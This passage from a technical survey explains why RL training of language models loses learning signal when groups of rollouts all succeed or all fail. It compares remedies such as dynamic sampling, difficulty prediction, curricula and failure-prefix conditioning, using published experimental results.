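*Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a student project at Stanford, shows why the total alone is a poor guide. Gupta used RLOO to train a model with half a billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, combining three or four numbers to reach a target. RLOO uses the leave-one-out baseline, so it also gets no signal from a group with identical rewards. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and a response without a readable answer earned 0.

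Over 100 steps, the share of groups with identical rewards stayed near 28 percent, even though the model's average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.56. At the start, most of these were groups in which every answer was wrong but well formatted, which made up 27 percent of all groups. By the end, most were all-correct groups, which made up 24 percent of all groups.

Vanishing signal doesn't seem to have been the main reason the run hit a limit. Gupta tested the trained model and four variants on 50 puzzles, giving each model 64 attempts per puzzle. All five failed on the same 11 puzzles, which all require multiplication or division. The share of responses without a readable answer also grew from 2 to 26 percent, nearly always because the model was still searching when it reached the length limit.

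The three-level reward also hides some of the lost learning signal. If half of a group's answers are wrong but readable and the other half are unreadable, their rewards differ, so the group isn't counted as unanimous. The model then learns about formatting but not arithmetic. This result comes from one small model on one task, so it shows that the total can be misleading but doesn't show how often.

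### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He and colleagues propose the total as a warning sign for poor training. Their Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have practically no spread:

ACR = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[σⱼ < τ]

N is the number of groups in the batch, σⱼ the standard deviation of rewards in group j, and τ a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. By this definition the ACR is a share of the groups in a batch, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of batches. A batch with a rate of 0.4 still has a gradient from the other 60 percent of its groups.

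When He and colleagues trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO on 500 MATH problems, an average of 28 to 45 percent of each model's groups were unanimous, meaning all-wrong or all-correct. They break this down for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had 24.8 percent all-wrong groups and 15.2 percent all-correct groups. Saturation therefore accounted for less than two fifths of its unanimous groups. They had picked the training problems because this model solved them 30 to 50 percent of the time. At those pass rates, fewer than 6 percent of groups of eight should be unanimous, so pass rates probably spread out quickly once training began.

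To test the ACR as a predictor, He and colleagues ran 245 configurations: five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. They compared the average ACR over the first 100 steps with final accuracy on 500 MATH test problems and fitted the line

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR

The correlation was −0.785 (R² = 0.617), so the fitted line accounts for 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. He and colleagues conclude that advantage collapse is "a primary bottleneck in GRPO training".

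The correlation doesn't establish that a high ACR causes poor results, because every factor varied in the experiments can affect accuracy in other ways. Small models produce more all-wrong groups, but they would score lower even if every group were mixed. Very easy problems produce all-correct groups, but they also leave the model little to learn. Larger groups are less often unanimous, but they also give the model more rollouts to learn from at each step.

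The paper's main experiment shows how much the starting model matters. The table gives accuracy on MATH before and after GRPO:

| Model | Average ACR | Before | After | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45% | 6.8% | 24.6% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40% | 31.8% | 58.6% | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 28.0% | 36.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35% | 63.0% | 68.9% | 5.9 |
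| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33% | 60.8% | 65.0% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28% | 68.4% | 72.5% | 4.1 |

The models with the lowest collapse rates had the highest final accuracy, mostly because they started high, while the two with the highest rates improved most. Collapse surely didn't help those two, but weak models fail more often and have more room to improve, and a correlation between collapse rate and final accuracy can't separate these effects.

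He and colleagues acknowledge that a low ACR isn't sufficient for good results. When they raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, the ACR fell from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. More random sampling makes fewer groups unanimous, partly by adding mistakes.

A better test keeps the model and the problems fixed and changes only what happens to unanimous groups. He et al. ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Replacing unanimous groups with mixed ones, as DAPO does, raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.3 percent on MATH and from 65.3 to 65.8 percent on GSM8K, but required 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dropping the unanimous groups without replacing them gave 67.1 percent on MATH and 66.2 percent on GSM8K, with no extra rollouts. Since those groups had no gradient, dropping them mainly makes the average update larger. Each method was run three times, with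 standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.8 points. The results suggest that collapse does some harm, but much less than one might expect from the correlation.

Even this test doesn't isolate saturation, because it treats all-correct and all-wrong groups alike. He and colleagues separated the two only when testing their own remedy, which adds artificial rewards to such groups. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points when they applied the remedy only to all-correct groups and 4.6 points when they applied it only to all-wrong groups.

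### What a saturated batch costs

Unanimous groups waste sampling and make the gradient noisier. To see how much, take a batch of 256 problems with eight rollouts each, 2,048 in total, and suppose that every problem has the same pass rate:

| Pass rate | Mixed groups | Rollouts without effect | Relative noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 254 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 213 | 344 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 146 | 882 | 1.3 |
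| 0.95 | 86 | 1,359 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 1,890 | 3.6 |

The last column shows the noise in the batch gradient relative to the gradient's size, compared with a batch of 256 mixed groups. This relative noise is proportional to one over the square root of the number of mixed groups, assuming that each contributes equal signal and equal noise. Refilling the batch with mixed groups avoids the extra noise but requires more sampling. Collecting 256 mixed groups takes about 6,100 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.95 and about 26,500 at 0.99.

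Real batches contain problems of varying difficulty, so an estimate of the loss based on their average pass rate can be too low. Suppose 128 of the 256 problems have a pass rate of 0.99, 64 have 0.9 and 64 have 0.5. The average is 0.845. About 110 groups will be mixed, compared with about 189 if every problem had a pass rate of 0.845. More than half of the 110 mixed groups come from the 64 hardest problems, and only about 10 come from the 128 easiest.

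#### Wasted sampling

Counting rollouts probably exaggerates the computing wasted on saturated problems, because correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. After Yoo and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its correct answers on five maths benchmarks averaged 1,047 tokens, while its wrong answers averaged 8,844. If lengths differ as much in training, an all-correct group takes about an eighth as much computing to generate as an all-wrong one. Extra sampling may also add little waiting time, since *DAPO* points out that when every rollout must finish before the update, the few longest answers usually determine how long the step takes.

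Some developers now give saturated problems fewer rollouts. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a technical report on a model for operations research, describes a version of GRPO for batches of 32 problems with eight rollouts each. If all answers to a problem were correct the last time it came up, it gets only two rollouts, enough for a quick check. The freed rollouts go to the other problems, raising them to at most 16 rollouts each. If half the problems in a batch were all-correct last time, this frees 96 rollouts and raises the other 16 problems from eight rollouts to 14 each.

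#### Noisier gradients

*QuasiMoTTo* (2026) describes the second drawback as a smaller effective sample size. Its method makes the rollouts for a problem more varied than independent samples would be. This produced fewer unanimous groups throughout training, and the model reached the same pass@1 in half as many steps. The more varied rollouts also cover more of the possible answers, which may explain part of the speed-up.

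How much the noise matters also depends on the training settings. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates the share of rollouts that survive filtering from how much the model learns per surviving rollout. It finds that changing the number of problems or the group size leaves learning per surviving rollout roughly the same if developers retune the other settings. So a small batch is not necessarily inefficient. But saturation shrinks the useful batch during the run, and settings that suited 250 mixed groups may not suit 80. Developers do not always change the settings mid-run. The DAPO team, for example, kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.

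With a fixed number of rollouts, developers must choose between more rollouts per problem and more problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), on training models to write fast programs, reports that more rollouts per problem left fewer problems without signal and fewer batches discarded, but each batch covered fewer problems. The researchers also enlarged the training batch, which improved the rate of correct programs by 10 to 25 percent across their training environments.

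## Filtering by pass rate and supplying harder problems

The obvious response to saturation is to stop training on problems the model already solves. A developer can remove these problems before training, discard their groups of rollouts after sampling, or predict which problems will give every rollout in a group the same reward and skip them. These methods help only while the training set still has problems of suitable difficulty. After that, the developer needs harder problems with reliable answers to check against.

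### Filters before training

To filter problems before training, the developer samples several answers to each problem from the starting model and keeps the problems whose pass rates fall within a chosen range. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, for example, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. They built their "easy" training set from about 6,000 problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.6, so even this set contained no saturated problems when training began.

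Filtering problems by the pass rates of weaker models takes less compute. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM team, 2025) describes training a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of parameters for the e-commerce company Shopee. The team removed problems that smaller models from outside the project consistently solved, because the large model would probably solve them every time too.

Small samples make these filters imprecise. If a model's pass rate on a problem is 0.9, eight sampled answers will all be correct 43 percent of the time, so a filter based on eight samples will often mistake the problem for a fully solved one. With 16 samples, this falls to 19 percent. But sampling 16 answers to each of the 17,000 problems in DAPO's training set takes 272,000 rollouts, which is a lot for a preliminary step, though developers can reuse the estimates in every run that starts from the same model.

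A more serious limitation is that training changes the model after the estimates are made. In the experiments by Yoo and colleagues, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter model produced all-correct groups only once training had begun. Polaris, a published training recipe, therefore repeats the measurement between stages of training, although the estimates still go out of date within each stage. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Polaris with plain GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Polaris averaged 38.7 percent on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.9 percent for GRPO, and took 11 percent more GPU time.

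### Dynamic sampling and its price

Dynamic sampling avoids stale estimates by using the current model's answers. In *DAPO*, each step needs 512 problems with mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. The system samples 16 answers to each of 512 problems, discards the groups that are all correct or all incorrect, and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with more problems until the buffer is full. When half of all groups are discarded, filling the buffer takes about 1,024 problems and 16,384 rollouts, and half of those rollouts are not used for training.

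Xu and Ding calculate the price for a single problem. Suppose the model keeps answering it until it has produced at least one success and one failure. With probability p the first answer is correct, and the wait for a failure then averages 1/(1 − p) further answers. With probability 1 − p the first answer is wrong, and the wait for a success averages 1/p. The expected number of answers N is

E[N] = p(1 + 1/(1 − p)) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

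DAPO does something slightly different. It samples a fixed group and moves on to another problem if the group is unanimous. If all problems had the same pass rate, the expected number of rollouts for each mixed group would be G divided by the chance that a group is mixed. The two costs compare as follows:

| Pass rate | Answers until one problem gives both outcomes | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 16 |
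| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 108 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,008 |

At high pass rates the two columns converge, because nearly all the rollouts go toward getting a failure. Real training sets also contain harder problems, which supply most of the mixed groups. The number of rollouts needed to fill a batch therefore depends on the share of groups that are mixed. If a fifth are mixed, the batch takes five times as many rollouts as it would if all were mixed. Xu, Bai and colleagues had about that share late in their run on MATH problems.

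Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, compared dynamic sampling with GRPO by training two models on DAPO's problems with groups of eight rollouts. Dynamic sampling used 2.2 times as many rollouts as GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 times as many with the 7-billion-parameter model. Training time rose by only 53 and 36 percent, respectively, because the updates took no longer. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 37.0 to 38.0 percent for the smaller model and from 45.2 to 45.6 percent for the larger.

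These gains are much smaller than the one that made the method popular. *DAPO* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 42 to 50 percent with dynamic sampling, the largest gain from any of its five additions to GRPO. It also reports that the model converged sooner, because it needed fewer updates. But the team added the techniques in one fixed order, with dynamic sampling last, so the eight-point gain may depend partly on the other four. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. Comparisons by training step make the method look more efficient than it is because, as Xu and Ding point out, published step counts cover only updates, and the number of sampling rounds can be several times higher.

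In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with and without dynamic sampling and found that it didn't help. Plain GRPO averaged 71.2 percent on four maths benchmarks, and GRPO with filtering and refilling averaged 70.6. Nearly all of the difference came from AIME problems, where plain GRPO scored 61.3 percent and the filtered run scored 58.1. The two runs were within 0.1 points of each other on two of the other benchmarks, and the filtered run was slightly ahead on the third. The 0.6-point gap in the averages is smaller than the variation He and colleagues found between repeated runs in their own experiments, so it is best read as no difference. Because of this result, Mohri and colleagues did not test whether filtering would help their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

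Their own method shrinks the updates by training on only some of the sampled rollouts. It chooses them with probabilities proportional to |A|/√c, where A is the rollout's advantage and c is the combined length of problem and answer. Rollouts in groups whose answers all get the same reward have zero advantage, so they are never chosen, and the method doesn't replace them. A lone failure among eight answers has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each success and, at equal length, is seven times as likely to be chosen. The method then reweights the chosen rollouts to keep the average update unbiased. With plain GRPO sampling, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 71.2 to 74.0 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points, but it matched plain GRPO's best AIME accuracy with 51 percent fewer tokens in the updates. The method doesn't reduce the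 computation needed to generate answers, which is where dynamic sampling requires more.

Refilling a batch also works poorly on some training systems. Khatri and colleagues used a system in which each set of processors generates answers for its own share of the problems. A set that drew many unanimous problems would have kept sampling while the others waited. When they tested DAPO's recipe, they therefore started with 1,280 rollouts per batch and dropped those from unanimous problems, which left more than the 768 rollouts per batch in their own recipe. They consider refilling similar in effect to using a larger batch. If so, some of the benefit credited to dynamic sampling may come from batch size. In their experiments, a batch of 2,048 raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645.

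### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Predicting pass rates before sampling avoids generating groups of answers that the system would discard. Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, adds a small text encoder, BERT, that estimates the model's current pass rate on a problem from the question alone. The encoder trains on the pass rates from each training step. DEPO doesn't use its predictions for the first 100 steps. After that, it samples answers only to problems with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

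Encoders trained this way tend to predict something near the average for every problem, which would make the filter useless. DEPO counters this with an extra loss term that penalizes the encoder unless it scores the harder of two problems as harder by some margin. As the weight of this term rises, the system rejects more problems. Accuracy peaked when it rejected about 41 percent of candidates, then fell because the filter was also removing useful problems. Even a perfect encoder would reject some useful problems, since a group of eight answers to a problem with a pass rate of 0.85 includes both correct and incorrect ones 73 percent of the time.

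On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO averaged 39.4 percent and GRPO 37.9 percent, with practically the same GPU time. The full DAPO recipe reached 39.8 percent but took 1.7 times as long. DAPO also changes the clipping and the loss, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling. When Zhao and colleagues kept DAPO's other changes and replaced only its dynamic sampling with their predictor, the score was 40.3 percent, with the same GPU time as plain GRPO. Predicting therefore worked at least as well as sampling and discarding, and took much less GPU time.

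DEPO's benefit depended on the training set. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it gained 0.3 points when trained on DAPO's problems, 0.8 on an easier collection and 1.5 on a harder one. Most of DAPO's problems were already near the right difficulty for that model, so the predictor had few to remove.

#### Exploring and exploiting

Predictors that favour problems known to be useful can keep selecting the same few for training. LEEPS, a method from Liang and colleagues, divides each pool of candidates in two. One part contains problems whose latest group was mixed. LEEPS samples these with a weight of a(1 − a), where a is the share of correct answers in that group, so a problem with four successes in eight gets more than twice the weight of one with seven. The other part contains new problems and those whose latest group was unanimous.

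LEEPS estimates a problem's difficulty from similar problems. Before training, it runs every question through the model and stores the internal activations at the last token. Questions with similar activations count as neighbours. It then estimates each question's pass rate from those of its neighbours, weighted by similarity, and prioritises problems with estimates near 0.5 and problems it has seldom tried.

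The split between the two parts is chosen to reach a target share of mixed groups, such as 90 percent. If 95 percent of recent groups from the first part and 70 percent from the second were mixed, drawing a fifth of the batch from the second part gives a mixed share of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

Liang and colleagues compared LEEPS with two earlier predictors. MoPPS keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass rate and favours intermediate ones. DPS models how a problem's status changes during training and picks those most likely to give a mixed group. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

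| Method | Rollouts, 1.5B | Hours | Score | Rollouts, 7B | Hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 573,000 | 6.8 | 37.0 | 369,000 | 12.1 | 45.2 |
| Dynamic sampling | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 38.0 | 768,000 | 16.4 | 45.6 |
| MoPPS | 573,000 | 7.0 | 38.0 | 369,000 | 12.7 | 45.8 |
| DPS | 573,000 | 7.0 | 38.2 | 369,000 | 12.7 | 45.8 |
| LEEPS | 573,000 | 6.8 | 39.2 | 369,000 | 12.1 | 47.5 |

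All three predictors did about as well as dynamic sampling or better, with half the rollouts or fewer. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because dynamic sampling accepts a group with one failure in eight as readily as an even split. It had the highest share of mixed groups, but fewer of its groups had success rates between 0.3 and 0.7. LEEPS's lead over the other predictors is less certain. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint within a set range, and much of the larger model's gain over GRPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have few problems. On the much larger OlympiadBench, LEEPS scored slightly below GRPO.

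### Dropping solved problems for good

ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues assembled, uses a blunter rule called No-Positive-Resampling. It records each problem's pass rate and, once that reaches 0.9, removes the problem from all later epochs. The rule relies on an observation from Polaris that problems usually stay easy for a model once they have become easy. It needs no extra sampling, because the pass rates come from ordinary training, but it will remove some problems too early. If the decision were based on a single group of 16 attempts, a problem with a true pass rate of 0.8 would reach the threshold 14 percent of the time.

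ScaleRL also leaves unanimous groups out of the loss without replacing them. Khatri and colleagues first tested the two filters separately, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each filter raised the estimated ceiling of the S-shaped curve they fitted to the held-out pass rate.

Yet they conclude that curricula mainly change how efficiently a model uses compute and hardly affect the ceiling. They base this on a second set of experiments, which reversed one choice at a time from the complete recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Putting unanimous groups back into the loss left the ceiling within 0.02 of those in the other runs, no more than the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe. The complete recipe was only somewhat more efficient.

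The longer runs deserve more weight. The curve fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the short runs left little data for estimating a distant ceiling, and the baseline recipe became unstable at about the point where those runs ended. But the longer runs settle the question only for leaving out unanimous groups. No-Positive-Resampling isn't in the list of reversed choices that accompanies the plotted curves, so the published evidence for permanent removal is a higher ceiling in a short run, and the general statement about curricula goes beyond that evidence.

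The effect of filtering may also depend on the training set. Khatri and colleagues used about 52,000 problems, many of which the model still couldn't solve reliably at the end of training. On a set like MATH, where three quarters of groups become all-correct, a filter could make a bigger difference to training speed, though it couldn't add new problems.

### Keeping the solved problems

Some methods reduce the number of unanimous groups without removing problems. *Each Prompt Matters* argues that rollouts from a very large model take too much compute to discard. Shopee's team therefore sampled more answers per problem, which cut the rate of unanimous groups by 17 percent, and stopped increasing the group size when further gains no longer justified the extra compute. They also added penalties for length and repetition. After these changes, about 5 percent of groups still had identical rewards.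 That figure understates how often all the answers in a group were equally correct, since a length penalty can give such answers different rewards.

How many rollouts to spend on each problem depends on the total budget. Cheng and colleagues write the number of rollouts in a run as

C = B · n · M

where B is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of dividing C. With a small budget, small groups and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best n rose and then levelled off: with 32 problems per batch, groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512.

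On the easy set, larger groups mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. This is consistent with failures becoming rarer during training, so that a larger group is needed to catch one. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the trend to the lower noise of larger groups. Their final recipes do not filter out unanimous groups. Khatri and colleagues found that group size made almost no difference, but they varied it only from 8 to 32 and reduced the number of problems to keep the total batch constant.

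#### Better-spread samples

A group can also include more failures without being larger. *QuasiMoTTo* assigns every possible answer a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 that is as wide as the answer's probability. To do this, it divides the interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then divides each segment among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. Picking a random point and taking the answer whose segment contains it is then the same as sampling from the model.

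Ordinary sampling picks the points for a group independently, so several can land close together and give near-identical answers. QuasiMoTTo spaces them evenly and shifts them all by the same random amount:

Uᵢ = ((i − 1)/k + Δ) mod 1

where k is the number of answers and Δ is random. Each point is still uniformly distributed, so each answer on its own is an exact sample from the model. Only the relationship between the answers changes.

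Coordinating the samples helps less as a problem saturates. Each answer still fails with probability 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, so the chance of at least one failure in a group of G rollouts can't exceed G(1 − p), however the samples are coordinated. With 16 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.95, that limit is 80 percent, compared with 56 percent for independent samples. At 0.99, the limit is 16 percent, and independent samples already reach 15 percent. Problems the model has almost mastered therefore probably contribute little to the halving of training steps that *QuasiMoTTo* reports.

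#### One answer per problem

Xu and Ding's method, SPO, replaces the group with a running estimate of each problem's pass rate. The estimate is α/(α + β), where α and β are counts of successes and failures. SPO shrinks both counts before adding each new result, so the estimate reflects roughly the last 8 to 25 answers.

A problem with α = 7.6 and β = 0.4 has an estimated pass rate of 0.95. If the next answer fails, its advantage is −0.95 before normalization over the batch. With the strongest shrinkage, the counts become 6.65 and 1.35, and the estimate drops to 0.83. A success on the next visit then earns +0.17 instead of the +0.05 it would have earned before the failure, so the problem again provides a stronger learning signal.

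SPO also samples problems with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the estimated pass rate. A problem at 0.95 comes up about half as often as one at 0.5, and a fully solved problem about one eleventh as often. SPO makes its initial estimates from eight answers to each problem, generated before training. In tests on AIME 2025, skipping that step made early training unstable and lowered the final result.

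SPO can also save time because no answer has to wait for the rest of its group. Xu and Ding simulated an agent whose tasks vary widely in length, and calculated a 4.35-fold speed-up from starting 48 tasks and training on the first 24 to finish. This could be counterproductive on maths problems, where wrong answers tend to be much longer than correct ones. Keeping the fastest answers would discard many of the failures, which are already scarce in a saturated training set.

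### Raising the difficulty

When no existing problem is hard enough, the most dependable source of new ones is a program that generates them. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems and games. Each has settings that control difficulty, such as the length of a list to sort or the number of pieces in a puzzle, and the generator can raise them whenever the model's pass rate gets too high. The supply of problems is practically unlimited, and errors are rare because a program also computes or verifies the answers. However, programs can generate suitable problems for only a few subjects, and some harder settings, such as a longer list, may test the ability to carry out many repetitive steps more than reasoning.

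*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts which categories of problem, such as difficulty levels, the model trains on as training proceeds. It treats each category as a slot machine with an unknown and changing payout. The payout is the average absolute value of the advantages that the category produced when the model last trained on it. The system picks categories with high recent payouts more often and keeps updating its estimates.

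The average size of the advantages tracks difficulty because, under GRPO's formula, it equals 2√(p(1 − p)) in a large group with pass rate p. It shrinks along with the update, from 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.20 at 0.99. As the model masters a category, that category's average falls and the system shifts to other categories. Chen, Lu and colleagues report that this method works better than a random order in planning puzzles, inductive reasoning and mathematics, especially on test problems harder than those in training. But the method only chooses among existing categories, so once the hardest of them saturates, the average is low in all of them.

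Another approach is to build hard problems from solved ones. Xu, Bai and colleagues' *Composition-RL* joins problems into a new one whose answer a checker can still verify. If the parts are independent and the model must get all of them right, the pass rates multiply. Joining two problems with pass rates of 0.95 gives 0.90, and it takes about 14 such problems to reach 0.5, or about 69 if each has a pass rate of 0.99. Joining a few deeply saturated problems therefore helps only if the combination adds difficulty of its own, for instance by making the model carry a result from one problem into the next. In programming, developers can also make a solved problem harder by writing stronger tests for it.

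#### Models that write their own problems

A model can also produce its own training problems if something else determines the correct answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves small Python tasks. It proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter computes the output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. As problem writer, the model earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, but nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This reward steers it away from saturated problems and towards those the solver rarely solves.

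Ordinary maths problems have no interpreter to check their answers, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's most common answer as correct. It trains one copy of the model to write problems and another to solve them. The problem-writing copy gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of answers treated as correct that were in fact correct fell from 79 to 63 percent.

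That decline is hard to avoid with this design. The problems with the most learning signal are those the solver often gets wrong, and on those the majority answer is unreliable. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the mistake more common, and the next vote favors it by a larger margin. Developers who have a stronger model can use it to supply better answers. At the frontier, even pooling several models, as in *MagicBeanStalk*, provides no verified answer to train on when none of them can solve the problem.

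Training on self-generated problems can also stall because the writer's reward measures difficulty but not novelty or usefulness. The writer can earn that reward with many variants of one awkward trick. The pass rates will then look suitable for training, but the solver will learn little that carries over to other problems.

### Whether models forget the problems they drop

Removing solved problems saves computing power, but later training might undo what the model learned from them. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, a problem the model always solves produces no gradient, so keeping it in the training set does not prevent this loss. If the model starts to fail the problem, some groups will contain both correct and incorrect answers, and the resulting updates push the pass rate back up. Permanently removing the problem prevents this correction.

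Khatri and colleagues do not report later pass rates on the problems they removed, but their validation set provides indirect evidence about forgetting. It contains 1,000 problems chosen at random from the same collection and is not filtered, so it should include a representative share of easy problems. The pass rate on this set kept rising while No-Positive-Resampling removed similar problems from training, whereas widespread forgetting would have lowered it. Smaller losses, or losses confined to a few unusual kinds of problem, could still go undetected in the average. All the problems were also from mathematics, where practice on hard problems probably keeps the easier skills in use.

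Forgetting is more of a concern when training moves to a new subject. Shopee's model trained first on code, mathematics and instruction following, then on e-commerce, tool use and general questions. *Each Prompt Matters* reports that, to prevent forgetting, the team kept some of the medium- and high-difficulty problems from the first stage in the second. They evidently thought these would be enough to preserve the easy skills, but the report doesn't compare this with a run that also kept the easy problems.

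Developers' published recipes differ in how they treat solved problems. The recipe in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* keeps them in rotation with two rollouts each. If a problem's pass rate has slipped to 0.8, two rollouts will reveal a failure only 36 percent of the time on any single visit, but they take little enough compute to repeat. According to Khatri and colleagues, the M1 recipe from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, drops unanimous groups from each batch. The problems themselves can still return. LEEPS also returns solved problems to the pool it explores, because a problem that gives a unanimous group now may give a mixed one later.

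Some researchers withhold solved problems for a different purpose, to keep further training from making the model's answers too similar. A developer with that aim may want to withhold a solved problem even when the model still occasionally fails it.

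## Finding failures on problems the model already solves

A model with a pass rate of 0.99 on a problem still fails about 10 times in 1,000 ordinary rollouts. Kim and colleagues argue that the model can still learn something from these failures, and that the difficulty is reaching them. If the model could start from a point where it succeeds half the time, 1,000 rollouts would contain about 500 failures.

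The argument holds only if what the model learns from rare mistakes on easy problems also helps it on harder ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by training a model on problems it already solved and measuring its accuracy on competition benchmarks it had not mastered. To reach the failures, they restarted the model partway through one of its wrong answers. A second method, Mixed-CUTS, produces new failures by making the model choose less likely words.

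### Restarting from a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues call their method failure-prefix conditioning. It prepares a new training set in four steps:

1. Sample 128 answers to each problem and select the problems with 121 to 127 correct answers.
2. Take one wrong answer to each selected problem and cut it off after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 percent of its length. This gives nine beginnings, or prefixes.
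3. Let the model complete each prefix 32 times and record the share of correct final answers.
4. Keep the prefix whose pass rate is nearest to 0.5 and attach it to the question as a new training prompt.

Suppose the model recovers from the first 30 percent of a wrong answer in 26 of 32 attempts, from the first 40 percent in 18, and from the first 50 percent in 11. The pass rates are 0.81, 0.56 and 0.34, so the method keeps the first 40 percent.

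In training, all 16 rollouts in a group continue from the same prefix, which replaces the start of the model's own reasoning. Because the prefix is part of the prompt, the update acts only on the continuation. This directly trains the model to recover from a mistake, but not to avoid making it.

Kim and colleagues, who trained with Dr. GRPO, aim for a pass rate of 0.5 because the learning signal is strongest there. A prefix that is too misleading would remove the signal again, because every continuation would fail. In the maze example from *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), most batches contained no success when training started from a misleading position, and GRPO made little progress until the model happened to find its way back.

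Prefixes can also make hard problems easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts the length of this prefix to reach a target pass rate. This can't help with saturated problems, because the method gives no prefix when the pass rate is already above the target. A prefix from an incorrect solution can lower the pass rate on these problems.

#### How many problems have a failure to start from

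Kim and colleagues sorted the 7,500 MATH training problems by how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved them:

| Correct answers out of 128 | Problems | Use in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 2,455 | None, since there is no wrong answer to cut |
| 121 to 127 | 2,147 | Saturated set, source of failure prefixes |
| 0 to 120 | 2,898 | Unsaturated set |

The model may still fail on some of the 2,455 problems in the first row, because 128 attempts can miss a rare failure. More sampling would find some of these failures, but at a pass rate of 0.999 each one takes 1,000 rollouts on average. As a model improves, more of its problems move into this row and the method takes more compute.

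### What the failure prefixes added

Kim and colleagues trained the model on several sets of problems and tested each version on five maths benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. For comparison, they selected 2,147 new medium-difficulty problems from DeepScaleR, each of which the model had solved in 14 to 18 of 32 attempts.

| Training set | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 40.6% |
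| Saturated MATH problems, from the question | 40.7% |
| All MATH problems | 40.9% |
| Unsaturated MATH problems | 41.7% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 44.0% |
| Saturated MATH problems, from failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| Failure prefixes and unsaturated problems together | 42.3% |

The two runs on saturated problems are the most informative comparison because they used the same problems and settings. Starting from the question raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while starting from a failure prefix raised it by 3.9. The failure-prefix run improved accuracy on all five benchmarks, including from 83.5 to 86.6 percent on MATH's test problems and from 24.0 to 27.1 percent on AIME 2025. The resulting model also recovered better from misleading beginnings in a separate test.

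The lead over the new medium-difficulty problems is less secure. Training limited answers to 8,000 tokens, not counting the failure prefix. When Kim and colleagues counted the prefix, the average for training with failure prefixes was 44.3 percent. When they raised the limit for the medium-difficulty problems to 12,000 tokens, because those need longer answers, the average for training on them rose to 44.4 percent. The two training sets worked about equally well, which is still a good result for problems that had seemed exhausted.

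The choice of prefix mattered little. Prefixes chosen for a target pass rate of 0.25 gave an average of 44.2 percent, and those chosen for 0.75 gave 43.9 percent. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute because it cuts every wrong answer at the same fraction of its length, without measuring any pass rates. Cutting at 25, 50 and 75 percent gave averages of 43.9, 44.3 and 44.1 percent.

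#### The drop when unsaturated problems are added

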